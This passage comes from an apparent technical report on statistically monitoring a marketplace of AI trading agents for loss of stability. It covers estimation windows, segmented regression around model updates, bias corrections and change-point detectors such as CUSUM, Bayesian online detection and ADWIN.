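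The regression method was tested on 75 years of simulated data, in which a parameter moved slowly through a bifurcation while a yearly cycle pushed the system up and down. A control simulation without the yearly cycle showed what a correct method should find. The test compared four ways to handle the cycle: the regression, a standard decomposition method called STL, subtraction of fitted waves, and subtraction of the long-term average for each calendar month. The last two also subtracted a five-year rolling average. The regression came closest to the control, while the other three could bias the recovery rate substantially.

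The test favoured the regression because the simulated cycle was a single cosine wave, which the fitted waves can reproduce almost perfectly. A marketplace whose rhythm changes on public holidays would be harder to fit. Smith and colleagues note that two separate steps would give exactly the same answer if both used ordinary least squares. The advantage of their method comes from treating the trend consistently and including uncertainty about the trend in the standard errors. If a window is too short to distinguish a slow recovery from a drifting level, the operator can see the standard error of lambda grow.

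The method also works with missing readings, so an operator can leave out the hours of an outage instead of interpolating them. Interpolated values resemble their neighbours, which would raise phi.

Choosing the trend's shape still takes judgement, as the team's work on a surging glacier shows. The ice speeds up along a curve before a surge. If the regression includes a quadratic term, a fall in lambda can count as slower recovery from disturbances. Without that term, lambda may fall only because the glacier is leaving its old speed, and Smith and colleagues say such a fall could no longer count as critical slowing down. A growing backlog in the marketplace could cause the same confusion.

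Like the older recipe, the regression requires lambda and the strength of the noise to be constant within each window. It allows the usual level to move, but it doesn't help if the agents' speed of recovery changes while the operator is measuring it.

### The best window under steady drift

Suppose phi rises by a steady amount d per hour. An estimate from the last r hours then has two errors. The first is the standard error from the first section, sqrt((1 − phi²)/r), which is 0.71/sqrt(r) at phi = 0.7. The second is a lag. The estimate describes roughly the middle of the window, r/2 hours ago, and phi has risen by d · r/2 since. Adding the two gives

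error ≈ 0.71/sqrt(r) + d · r/2

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

r = (0.71/d)^(2/3)

At this length the standard error is exactly twice the lag, and the total is 1.5 · (0.51 · d)^(1/3).

| Drift d per hour | Time for phi to rise by 0.1 | Best window | Error at the best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 417 days | 1,720 hours | 0.026 |
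| 0.0001 | 42 days | 370 hours | 0.056 |
| 0.0003 | 14 days | 180 hours | 0.080 |
| 0.001 | 4 days | 80 hours | 0.12 |

At d = 0.0001 the exact window length isn't critical, since the 540-hour window has an error of 0.058 and the best window has an error of 0.056. At d = 0.001 the 540-hour window is useless, with an error of 0.30, because its estimate reflects the marketplace of eleven days ago. The best window reduces the error to 0.12, which is still larger than the 0.1 rise the operator wants to detect.

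Adding the two errors is slightly pessimistic. If the operator combines their squares instead, the best window at d = 0.001 is about 100 hours and the error is 0.087, still nearly as large as the rise. But the formula leaves out a bias that matters in short windows. Because the operator estimates the mean from the same readings, the estimate of phi is too low by about (1 + 3 · phi)/r, which is 0.006 in a window of 540 hours and 0.04 in one of 80.

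The lag cancels when an operator compares two successive windows of equal length to see whether phi is rising, because both windows lag by the same amount. However, phi keeps rising while the windows fill. At d = 0.0001, a comparison with the same error rates as before (5% false alarms and 80% detection) takes about 785 hours per window. By the end of the second window, 65 days after the start, phi has risen from 0.7 to about 0.86. At d = 0.001, each window needs roughly 150 hours and phi reaches 1 after 300 hours, so the warning would arrive at about the same time as the collapse.

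Learning theorists met the same trade-off earlier, when studying programs that learn a rule from examples while the rule is changing. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, proved that for certain classes of rules, no algorithm can tolerate change above a maximum speed, even with unlimited computing power. This maximum is proportional to the square of the acceptable error, so halving the acceptable error reduces the maximum speed to a quarter.

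Halving the error is harder in the marketplace, where readings are noisy. The error there grows with the cube root of d, so the drift must be eight times slower. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the general version. If v measures the complexity of what the program has to learn and Delta is the largest change per step, the two errors are of the order of sqrt(v/r) and r · Delta, and the best achievable total is of the order of (v · Delta)^(1/3). They note that this rate is tight, so no method can beat it by more than a constant factor when the drift may go in any direction. A smaller error is possible when the drift is known to be smooth, and models that let phi vary continuously are designed to use that smoothness.

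In practice nobody knows d in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal's own contribution is a rule that works without it:

1. Estimate the quantity of interest from the most recent r readings and again from the most recent 2r.
2. If the two estimates differ by no more than chance allows, double r and repeat.
3. If they differ by more, stop and keep r.

If the readings are independent, the resulting error is provably within a constant factor of the error guarantee for the best window chosen with knowledge of the drift. Hourly backlogs are not independent, so for phi the rule is only a guide. The rule can also react only to changes large enough to stand out from chance variation. Suppose phi was 0.7 in the older half of a 540-hour window and 0.8 in the newer half. The estimates from 270 and 540 hours would differ by about 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.03. If the operator stops at a difference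 of two standard errors, the rule catches the change only about one time in three.

### When data from before a break still help

Phi may also change in a single jump, for instance when many agents switch models on the same day. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed, for economic forecasts, that it can be better to keep some data from before such a jump. The older data bias the estimate but also reduce its variance, and the second effect can be larger.

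For phi the condition is simple. Let there be n readings since the break and m from before it, and let the break have changed phi by delta. Using only the new readings gives a squared error of (1 − phi²)/n on average. Pooling everything reduces the variance to (1 − phi²)/(n + m) but adds a bias of delta · m/(n + m). Comparing the two, pooling is better if

delta² < (1 − phi²) · (1/n + 1/m)

The right side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two stretches' estimates, so the old data help as long as the true change is smaller than that standard error.

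Suppose an operator has 240 hourly readings from before a switch and only 48 from after it. Pooling them estimates the current phi better than using the new readings alone, unless the switch changed phi by more than 0.11. If the change was 0.05, the typical error is 0.10 with the new readings alone and 0.06 with all of them. Eight days later there are 240 new readings, and pooling helps only if the change was below 0.065.

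But the operator doesn't know delta. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) explains that the date of a recent break may be easy to find, but its size is hard to estimate because there is so little data after it. The paper adds that there seems to be no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing a window.

Several methods use the data to choose the window length. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 readings whose mean jumps halfway through. The average over all 500 lies midway between the old and new means, and the average over the last 250 lies near the new one. If the squared gap between these two averages exceeds a threshold, the method keeps the shorter window. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports that in simulated forecasts, a selected window cut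 the relative forecast error by at least 0.28 compared with the full record when there was a break or a smooth change. When nothing had changed, it did about as well as the full record.

Those are forecasting problems, where some bias is acceptable if it makes the error smaller. The operator may instead want to know whether the switch made the marketplace less stable, and pooling pulls the new estimate toward the old value. In the example with 48 new hours, pooling hides five-sixths of any change. Old data can improve an estimate of the current phi, but they shouldn't be included in the "after" side of a before-and-after comparison.

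### Trying a grid of settings and reporting all of it

No formula settles both choices, so the operator should try a range of settings and report every result. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, did this for seven crashes in the market for Bitcoin perpetual futures, contracts that let traders bet on the price with borrowed money. He combined different detrending widths, rolling windows and lengths of history into 39 settings. For each variable, he reported how many settings gave a statistically significant rising trend.

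Before the crash of October 2025, lag-1 autocorrelation in the price rose significantly in only 4 of the 39 settings. An analyst who tried a few settings and published the best one could have presented any of those four as a warning. Even a rise that appears in most settings before one crash may not appear before another. Autocorrelation in the ratio of buy to sell orders rose significantly in 29 settings before the October 2025 crash but in only 1 before the crash of August 2024, when autocorrelation in the price rose significantly in 28.

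A trend that appears at most settings in the grid is less likely to come from a lucky choice of settings, but it can still fail to recur. All 39 settings reuse the same few days of data, so a chance movement in those days can appear in most of them. Overlapping windows also produce false positives in Garcia Seuma's significance tests.

For the marketplace, a reasonable procedure would be as follows.

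1. Before looking at any trend, write down how quickly disturbances normally fade, which cycles the backlog follows, and how long the inventory suggests that the population stays roughly the same.
2. Choose a range of windows. Each should cover at least two full weeks if the regression includes a weekly cycle, and none should be longer than the period over which phi could plausibly be constant. Windows of 336, 540 and 810 hours would be a start.
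3. Choose several ways to remove trends. The operator could keep the daily and weekly cycles in every regression and vary the slow part between a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve.
4. Estimate the change in phi, with its standard error, for all nine combinations.
5. Publish all nine. If some settings are unsuitable, give the reason, as Lenton and colleagues did when they ruled out curves too stiff to follow the Vostok trend. A weak result isn't a reason.

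If phi rises with a fitted constant but not with a fitted straight line, the likely cause is a trend in the usual backlog. If it rises only in the longest windows, the shorter ones may hold too few readings, or the long ones may span a jump in the usual level. Dakos and colleagues note that testing a grid of settings can show which ones maximise the trend in the indicator, but they advise choosing settings based on the characteristics of the data.

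Sometimes no window is adequate. With steady drift, this happens when the smallest possible error is as large as the change the operator wants to detect. For a change of 0.1 from phi = 0.7, the limit is reached when phi rises by about 0.0006 per hour, or 0.1 in about a week. With abrupt changes, it happens when there are too few readings between them for the comparison, as with the ten-day gaps between large switches in the first section. The operator should then report that the hourly record is not enough to reliably distinguish a phi of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

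## Using deployment records to divide the data

An operator who keeps the inventory knows many update dates from provider notices, changelogs, probes and the agents' owners. A rolling window ignores these dates, but the operator can use them to divide the record into version segments, each containing the data between two successive changes.

Health researchers have long used interrupted time series analysis to study the effects of an event that happened at a known date. The method projects the trend from before the event and compares the projection with what happened afterwards. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* describes it as a way to evaluate measures such as new vaccines and cycle helmet laws.

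### A change of level and a change of slope

The usual model is a segmented regression. For an update at hour T, it is

B(t) = b0 + b1 · t + b2 · D(t) + b3 · (t − T) · D(t) + e(t)

where B(t) is the backlog, D(t) is 0 before the update and 1 from then on, and e(t) is the error. The coefficient b0 is the starting level and b1 is the hourly trend before the update. The jump at the update is b2, and b3 is the change in the hourly trend. If b2 is −150 orders and b3 is +0.2, the update cuts the backlog by 150 orders at once, but the gain shrinks by 0.2 an hour and is gone after 750 hours.

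In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied this design to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI companions and computed each topic's share of each day's texts. The share reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations, and the share devoted to creative work, such as companion photos, fell by 0.69. Reactions to model changes kept growing afterwards. The release almost certainly caused the initial rise, since people were discussing model changes. The fall in creative posts is weaker evidence, because a rise in one topic's share lowers the others even if people post as many photos as before.

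The errors in such a regression usually persist from one reading to the next. Ordinary least squares still estimates the coefficients without bias, but it assumes the errors are independent. When phi, the correlation between successive errors, is 0.7, the true standard error of an average level is about 2.4 times the reported one. Prais-Winsten regression corrects for this as follows.

1. Fit the regression by ordinary least squares and estimate the lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals. Call it p.
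2. Replace each reading B(t) with B(t) − p · B(t−1), and transform the explanatory variables in the same way. Multiply the first reading by sqrt(1 − p²), since it has no predecessor.
3. Fit the regression again, re-estimate p, and repeat until p settles.

Newey-West, a popular alternative to Prais-Winsten, keeps the original coefficients and only widens the standard errors. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (Linden, 2026) compares the two methods in simulations. With strongly persistent errors and 100 periods, Newey-West produced false positives in 50–57% of runs, while Prais-Winsten stayed near the intended 5%.

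The choice of method also matters with real data. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 34 months of hospital infection rates, ten before a switch to bleach cleaning and 24 after. The p-value for the drop in level ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, depending on the method.

### One phi for all segments

In these studies autocorrelation is a nuisance to remove. The marketplace operator wants to measure it, and the regression from the previous section needs only one change, a separate usual level mu_s for each segment s:

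B(t+1) − mu_s = phi · (B(t) − mu_s) + noise

The estimate of phi uses each reading's deviation from its segment's mean. Each deviation is multiplied by the next one in the same segment, so no pair straddles an update. Phi is the sum of these products across all segments, divided by the sum of the squared deviations. Linden explains that Prais-Winsten software treats interrupted records in much the same way, pooling the products from all segments and starting again at each one.

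This removes the false rise in phi that comes from jumps in the usual backlog. It also lets the operator combine segments that are too short to use alone. Twenty-two segments of 25 hours hold 550 readings, about as many as the 540-hour window.

### How short segments hide a loss of stability

Unfortunately, the pooled estimate is too low. Like an overly flexible filter, the mean of a short segment absorbs part of any surge. For segments of L readings, the bias is about

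−(1 + phi)/(L − 1)

Economists call this the Nickell bias. The previous section gave a bias of (1 + 3 · phi)/r for a single window of r readings. Pooling many segments removes the 2 · phi part, which comes from dividing one noisy sum by another, but the 1 + phi part remains because each segment's mean has to be estimated separately.

*To center or not to center* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) reports the same bias in simulated studies of mood, where each person has their own average and phi measures how long a mood lasts. With 20 readings per person, a true phi of 0.3 was estimated at about 0.23. The bias was −0.027 with 50 readings and −0.013 with 100, both as the formula predicts. Adding more people did not reduce the bias. With 20 readings each, the 95% confidence interval contained the true value 76% of the time for 20 people but only 20% of the time for 100, because the interval had narrowed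 around a biased estimate.

The table applies the formula to the marketplace, using the rates of change from earlier sections.

| Average segment | Where the rate comes from | Estimate if phi is 0.7 | Estimate if phi is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 hours | No updates in the window | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 102 hours | Log-probability study | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 36 hours | Border-input study | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 25 hours | Illustration | 0.63 | 0.72 |
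| 14 hours | Each endpoint changes every two months | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Suppose the operator measured a phi of 0.70 during a quiet month. Updates then become frequent, the segments shrink to 25 hours, and the true phi rises to 0.8. The new estimate is 0.72, so the increase looks like noise. If the true phi had risen to 0.77, the estimate would have stayed at 0.70.

The correction is simple, because the bias depends on so little. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) proves that the error in the equation used to estimate phi does not depend on the segments' levels, their starting values or the size of the shocks. Solving the approximate formula for the true value gives

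phi = (r · (L − 1) + 1)/(L − 2)

where r is now the pooled estimate. With L = 25, an estimate of 0.63 becomes 0.70. If the segments differ in length, their average length is a reasonable value for L, although the formula understates the bias when segments are as short as 14 hours.

The half-panel jackknife corrects the bias without needing a formula for it. As *Inference for the panel ARMA-GARCH model* (2024) explains, the analyst estimates phi from the full segments, then from all the first halves and from all the second halves. The corrected value is twice the full estimate minus the average of the two half estimates. For 50-hour segments and a true phi of 0.7, the full estimate would be about 0.665 and the half estimates would average 0.629, so the corrected value would be 0.701.

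An operator who only wants to know whether phi has changed can also cut the quiet month into 25-hour pieces and subtract each piece's own mean. The estimates for both periods then have nearly the same bias, and a rise in phi from 0.7 to 0.8 shows up as a rise of about 0.096. Hamaker and Grasman similarly found that subtracting each person's mean distorts the average phi much more than it distorts differences in phi between people.

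In a 540-hour window, cutting the data at an update lowers the estimate by about 0.003. Not cutting there raises the estimate by the same amount if the update shifts the usual backlog by a fifth of a standard deviation halfway through the window. The operator should therefore cut only at updates likely to cause a larger shift, and can ignore most changes to a single average endpoint.

### Letting phi differ between versions

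A single phi for the periods before and after an update can't show whether the update made the marketplace less stable. The operator can let phi differ between the two periods by adding a term in which D(t) multiplies the deviation from the usual level. The term's coefficient is the change in phi. Cruz, Bender and Ombao (2017), in *A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data*, developed a model of this kind for hospitals, in which both the autocorrelation and the variance may change after an intervention. The variance should be allowed to change here too, because a new model may trade in larger bursts without slowing recovery.

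It is better to group the segments before a major update separately from those after it, and to estimate a mean for each segment but only one phi per group. A phi estimated from a single 25-hour segment has a standard error of about 0.14, and Turner and colleagues found that estimates from fewer than 24 readings were often negative even when the true autocorrelation was positive. Each group still needs about 540 readings to detect a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, and the groups need the bias correction if their segments differ in length.

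### Staged rollouts and overlapping updates

Providers and owners often introduce a new version gradually. In that case the share of order volume on the new version, s(t), replaces the on/off variable D(t). If the marketplace's hourly clearing rate is the volume-weighted average of the two versions' rates, then

phi(t) = phi_old + s(t) · (phi_new − phi_old)

If the operator instead switches D(t) to 1 on the first day of a steady ten-day rollout, the average share over the next 22.5 days is 78%, and the estimated effect shrinks in proportion. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, warn of the same problem in phased health programmes. A rollout that stops at half the volume shows half the effect, so detecting it takes about four times as many readings.

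The effect can also build up slowly, for instance while agents fill their memories with the new model's notes. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Interrupted time series model*, model this by having the effect keep a share delta of its previous value each hour and gain a fixed amount omega. The effect levels off at omega/(1 − delta), so if delta is 0.9, an effect of 30 orders in the first hour grows to 300. Delta describes how gradually the update's effect builds up and is separate from phi. When the update is rolled back, the on/off variable returns to 0. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) used a similar design for a hospital's mortality-prediction tool, with separate terms for the start and end of its use.

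When two updates arrive in the same hour and stay in place, no regression can separate their effects. Updates that overlap only partly are easier to separate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates of three changes that made its coding agent worse in spring 2026. A lower default for reasoning effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and an instruction to write briefly lasted from 16 to 20 April. Each change affected a different part of the traffic, so their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

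With these dates, an analyst could estimate the bug's effect by comparing the 22 days when only the lower effort setting was in force with the next 12, when both were. Hourly readings from those periods would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in phi from 0.7 to about 0.82. The brevity instruction arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, and their effects can be separated only because the instruction was removed four days later. Without the log, an outsider would have had a single series with the effects of all these changes mixed together. Even Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it.

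### Updates made because trouble had begun

Segmented regression assumes that the old trend would have continued without the update. This assumption often fails when a problem prompted the update. Hospitals change their cleaning during outbreaks, as Turner and colleagues note, and Anthropic reversed its effort setting after users complained.

Suppose phi stays at 0.7 and owners replace their models whenever the estimate from a 540-hour window exceeds 0.75. Chance produces such an estimate about one time in twenty, and those estimates average 0.76. Estimates from the next window average 0.70, so a replacement that has no effect appears to lower phi by 0.06.

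Extrapolating a trend can make this worse. Baicker and Svoronos discuss Ashenfelter's dip, the finding that people's earnings tend to fall just before they enter job training. If the fall is temporary, a regression projects it into the future and counts the whole recovery as an effect of the training. In the marketplace, if a backlog climbed by five orders an hour before an emergency update, the regression would project 500 more orders after 100 hours, even if the surge was about to end by itself.

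The same paper tests the design against an experiment. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer some uninsured adults public health insurance, and comparing winners with losers showed that insurance increased emergency visits. When Baicker and Svoronos ignored the losers and analysed the winners as an interrupted time series, they found a large, statistically significant decrease in visits. They also cite a reanalysis of nine trials in health facilities, where the design agreed with the experiment in all but one case. Outside events are less likely to affect local changes like these, but a marketplace open to any agent is probably more like Oregon than like a single clinic.

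The log should record why each update happened. A provider's scheduled redirect is better evidence than an emergency replacement, because the provider did not choose the date based on this marketplace's backlog. For emergency updates, the operator can exclude the troubled hours from the baseline, though this leaves less data. A comparison group running at the same time would give stronger evidence than either approach.

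### Placebo dates and gaps in the log

A placebo test repeats the analysis at dates when no update took place. If the changes at those dates are as large as the change at the real date, the update probably did not cause the change. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) used this test to study how scientific writing changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The effect was largest at the real date in 19 of 20 comparisons, but earlier dates often gave effects in the same direction.

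| Feature of AI papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "across" | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 4.80 | 6.10 |
| Use of the em dash | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2.35 |

The placebo dates are in January of each year. For "across", the placebo estimates grow by about 0.6 a year, and the estimate for the real date, November 2022, is close to what that trend predicts. A steadily accelerating habit could produce the same pattern. The evidence for a break is stronger for the em dash, because its real estimate is twice the last placebo estimate.

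Phi has few placebo dates because each needs 45 days of data. A year of data allows only eight separate comparisons, including the real one, so an update that did nothing would still show the largest change one time in eight. For an emergency update, the best placebo dates are past moments when the estimate was just as high and nobody intervened.

Logs often have gaps too. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a platform where an unknown share of users had the new AI feature during a six-month trial. The paper's interrupted time series dated the change to the start of the trial, which kept those six months of data but mixed users with and without the feature. The marketplace operator could instead treat a rollout with unknown shares as a separate segment and compare the periods before and after it. If the log gives only the day of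 an update, dropping that day removes 24 readings.

Missing entries are harder to handle because an unrecorded jump in the usual backlog stays inside a segment and raises the estimate of phi. The log should also include events unrelated to models, such as a new trading fee or a change in how the marketplace counts unfilled orders, because either can shift the backlog on the day of an update.

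## Detecting unrecorded breaks in the monitored series

Some changes never appear in the log. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the model Grok with an altered system prompt. The explanation was a rogue employee in two cases and a bad update in the third. Probing the models directly can catch such a change, but not a rewritten agent prompt or a new group of traders. The operator can also search the backlog record for change points, which are moments when the process generating the data changes abruptly.

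Online methods examine each reading as it arrives. Offline methods search a complete record afterwards and can place a break more accurately because they have data from both sides of it.

### From backlogs to prediction errors

Most of these methods assume independent readings, but with phi at 0.7 the backlog stays high for hours after a surge, much as it would after a jump in its usual level. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), an analysis of a long English temperature record, warns that conclusions about breaks can be drastically wrong if the analyst ignores autocorrelation. In the marketplace, a standard test tuned to give at most one false alarm in 10,000 hours would give several a month.

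The remedy is to subtract from each reading what the previous hour predicts:

e(t) = (B(t) − mu) − phi · (B(t−1) − mu)

If nothing has changed, these one-step prediction errors are the hourly shocks, which are independent. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes the general principle that methods built for independent data work well on such errors.

The subtraction also removes most of a jump. Suppose the usual backlog rises by 100 orders. The first error is 100 too large, but an hour later the prediction includes 70 of the extra orders, and every error from then on is only 30 too large. The lasting shift in the errors is (1 − phi) times the jump.

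*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that looks for both the large first error and the smaller ones after it. The researchers tried it on three series of about 800,000 readings from telecommunications equipment. In the first series it found 4,030 breaks, against 3,100 for a standard test on the prediction errors and 889 for the same standard test on the raw readings. Nobody knows how many were real, but the researchers set all three tests to the same false-alarm rate, so most of the extra detections are probably real if their model of the autocorrelation was right.

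Raw readings are sometimes a reasonable choice. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) found that a standard test with a suitably raised threshold does almost as well as one that models the autocorrelation, until the autocorrelation reaches about 0.7, which is the level in the marketplace's readings.

The bigger difficulty is that the operator needs phi to find the breaks, but needs a stretch without breaks to estimate phi. Fan and colleagues used a stretch of 1,000 readings, which would be 42 days of hourly backlogs. In their simulations with strong autocorrelation and a short quiet stretch, their test did worse than one that ignored autocorrelation. Hidden jumps in the quiet stretch can also inflate the estimate of phi. If they raise it from 0.7 to 0.8, the prediction errors retain only 20% of any later jump instead of 30%, and each hour provides less than half as much evidence of that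 jump. The pooled, bias-corrected estimate from known version segments is a safer starting point.

Fan and colleagues set their threshold by simulation, in a way that allows for the uncertainty in phi:

1. Estimate phi and the noise from the quiet stretch.
2. Simulate an unchanging series as long as the quiet stretch and the planned monitoring period together.
3. Re-estimate phi from the first part of the simulated series, run the test on the rest, and note the highest value of the test statistic.
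4. Repeat this many times, and choose the threshold that only an acceptable share of the simulated series exceed.

### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. Scale the prediction errors to a standard deviation of 1, and let delta be the lasting shift in them that the operator wants to detect. The test keeps one running number, W, which starts at zero:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + delta · (e(t) − delta/2))

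The operator raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. Errors above delta/2 increase W, and smaller ones reduce it, but never below zero. A long quiet period therefore doesn't build up a deficit that would delay detection of a later jump.

In the marketplace, one standard deviation of the backlog equals 1.40 standard deviations of the hourly shocks, and 30% of a jump persists, so a jump of one standard deviation in the backlog gives a delta of 1.40 × 0.30 = 0.42. An error of 0 lowers W by 0.088, and an error of 1 raises it by 0.33. A second CUSUM with the signs reversed detects falls.

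The term added to W is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the changed model explains the new reading than the old model does. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how to extend this to readings that depend on earlier ones. To look for a rise in phi from 0.7 to 0.8, the operator predicts each backlog twice, once with each value. The operator then subtracts the squared error for 0.8 from the squared error for 0.7 and adds half the result to W, so W rises when 0.8 predicts better.

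CUSUM requires the operator to specify the size of the change in advance. When the size is unknown, a generalised version tries every size and every possible date. Fan and colleagues made this practical for long records, with computation per reading that grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings.

With b set to the logarithm of 10,000 (9.2), CUSUM's false alarms are at least 10,000 hours apart on average. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no test has the shortest delay for every possible date of a change. Lorden therefore judged tests by their worst-case delay, and CUSUM is the best possible test by that standard. The proof assumes that the operator knows the distribution of the readings both before and after the change.

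### Delay against false alarms

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated series whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. With a threshold of b = 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alarm at reading 112.

For rare false alarms, their survey gives the approximate delay as

delay ≈ log(A) / I

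where A is the average number of hours between false alarms and I is the average hourly gain in W after the change. For a jump of one standard deviation, I is 0.42²/2, or 0.088. With A = 10,000, the delay is about 105 hours.

When phi changes, the two predictions differ by a tenth of the backlog's distance from its usual level. The variance of that distance is 2.78 at phi = 0.8, so I = 0.01 · 2.78/2 = 0.0139. The delay is about 660 hours, or four weeks. At the rate of model changes in the log-probability study, six or seven more endpoints would change in that time.

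Reducing false alarms adds relatively little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of A. With one false alarm per 100,000 hours, the delays would be a quarter longer.

These delays are longer than they need to be, because for small changes a threshold of 9.2 gives far fewer false alarms than the guaranteed maximum. If the operator tuned each threshold by simulation to give one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the delays would be roughly 65 and 260 hours. Errors in estimating phi and the usual backlog would lengthen them again.

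### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM only decides whether to raise an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead compute a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last break. The main setting is the hazard H, the chance of a break in any given hour. If breaks come every 540 hours on average, H is 1/540. With each new reading, the operator updates the probabilities as follows:

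1. For each possible run length r, calculate how likely the new reading is, based only on the data since the corresponding break.
2. Multiply this by the current probability of r and by 1 − H. The result goes to run length r + 1.
3. Repeat the multiplication with H in place of 1 − H, and add up the results for all values of r. The sum goes to run length 0.
4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
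5. For each run length, update the estimated mean and any other quantities that the prediction needs.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same likelihoods, so with a constant hazard the probability of run length 0 is always exactly H and cannot signal a break. A break becomes visible over the hours after it occurs, as probability moves from long run lengths to short ones. The operator should therefore watch a quantity such as the probability that the last break was less than 72 hours ago.

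The hazard works much like a threshold. With H = 1/540, the evidence for a break at a particular hour has to outweigh odds of about 540 to 1 against it. For a jump of one standard deviation, log evidence accumulates at 0.088 nats per hour, so this takes about 70 hours. If the operator expects breaks ten times less often, it takes about 26 hours longer.

Provider records help set the hazard. At the rates Chauvin and colleagues measured, one of 100 endpoints would change every 40 hours on average at Fireworks and every 110 hours at Chutes. Most of these changes hardly affect the backlog, so its hazard should be lower than those rates imply.

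The probabilities are exact if the hazard and the model of the data are right. The method has no guaranteed false alarm rate, so the operator has to check the rate by simulation. Adams and MacKay assume that readings within each segment are independent. The operator can meet this assumption by applying the method to prediction errors, or avoid it by using a prediction in step 1 that includes phi.

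Adams and MacKay applied the method to measurements from the drilling of a well, where the mean changes from one layer of rock to the next. The probable run length dropped to near zero at the visible jumps, and the predictions became less certain just after each jump because there was little new data. The operator of a monitor can use the run-length probabilities to average estimates of phi over all plausible start dates for the current segment, instead of relying on a single date.

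### ADWIN and concept drift

Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the distribution or relationship that a model has learned. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, list four usual types: abrupt, recurring, gradual and incremental. One of the best-known detectors is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

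1. Add the new reading to the window.
2. Consider every way of splitting the window into an older part of n1 readings and a newer part of n2.
3. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a threshold for any split, drop the older part and go back to step 2.

Komiyama and colleagues use the threshold

sqrt(log(1/delta) / (2 · n1)) + sqrt(log(1/delta) / (2 · n2))

Here delta is ADWIN's only setting, and a smaller value means fewer false alarms. The original formula combines n1 and n2 differently, and the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) gives a third version, so an operator should check which version the software uses.

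Bifet and Gavaldà gave bounds on ADWIN's rates of false alarms and missed changes. Komiyama and colleagues point out that the proof is incomplete because it treats the window's length as fixed when it depends on the data, and they supply new bounds. If delta is 1/T³ and nothing changes, the chance of any false alarm in T readings is at most 2/T. If the mean drifts by up to b per reading, the error is of the order of b^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The best fixed window has an error of the same order, which ADWIN achieves without knowing b.

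The guarantee holds for readings of any distribution within the range, so ADWIN needs many readings to detect a change. Suppose the range covers ten standard deviations of the prediction errors and T is 10,000. To detect a jump of one standard deviation in the backlog, ADWIN would need about 31,000 hourly readings, or three and a half years of data, on each side of the jump. A threshold based on normally distributed errors with a known standard deviation would reduce this to about 1,250 hours. Part of the difference from CUSUM's 105 hours comes from ADWIN's much stricter limit on false alarms. Even so, ADWIN suits streams with thousands of readings a minute better than an hourly backlog.

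ADWIN compares means, but the operator can also use it to track phi. The operator multiplies each hour's prediction error by the previous hour's distance from the usual backlog, then runs ADWIN on the products. Their average is zero while phi is unchanged and positive once phi has risen.

### Searching a complete record

*Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues, 2020) groups most offline methods into two families. One family compares the means on either side of each possible cut and multiplies the difference by sqrt(n1 · n2/(n1 + n2)), where n1 and n2 are the numbers of readings on each side, so that comparisons based on more readings count for more. Binary segmentation cuts the record where this statistic is largest and repeats the search within each part. It can miss a temporary rise, because the jumps up and down partly cancel when the whole record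 is averaged. Wild binary segmentation avoids this by also searching many randomly chosen stretches.

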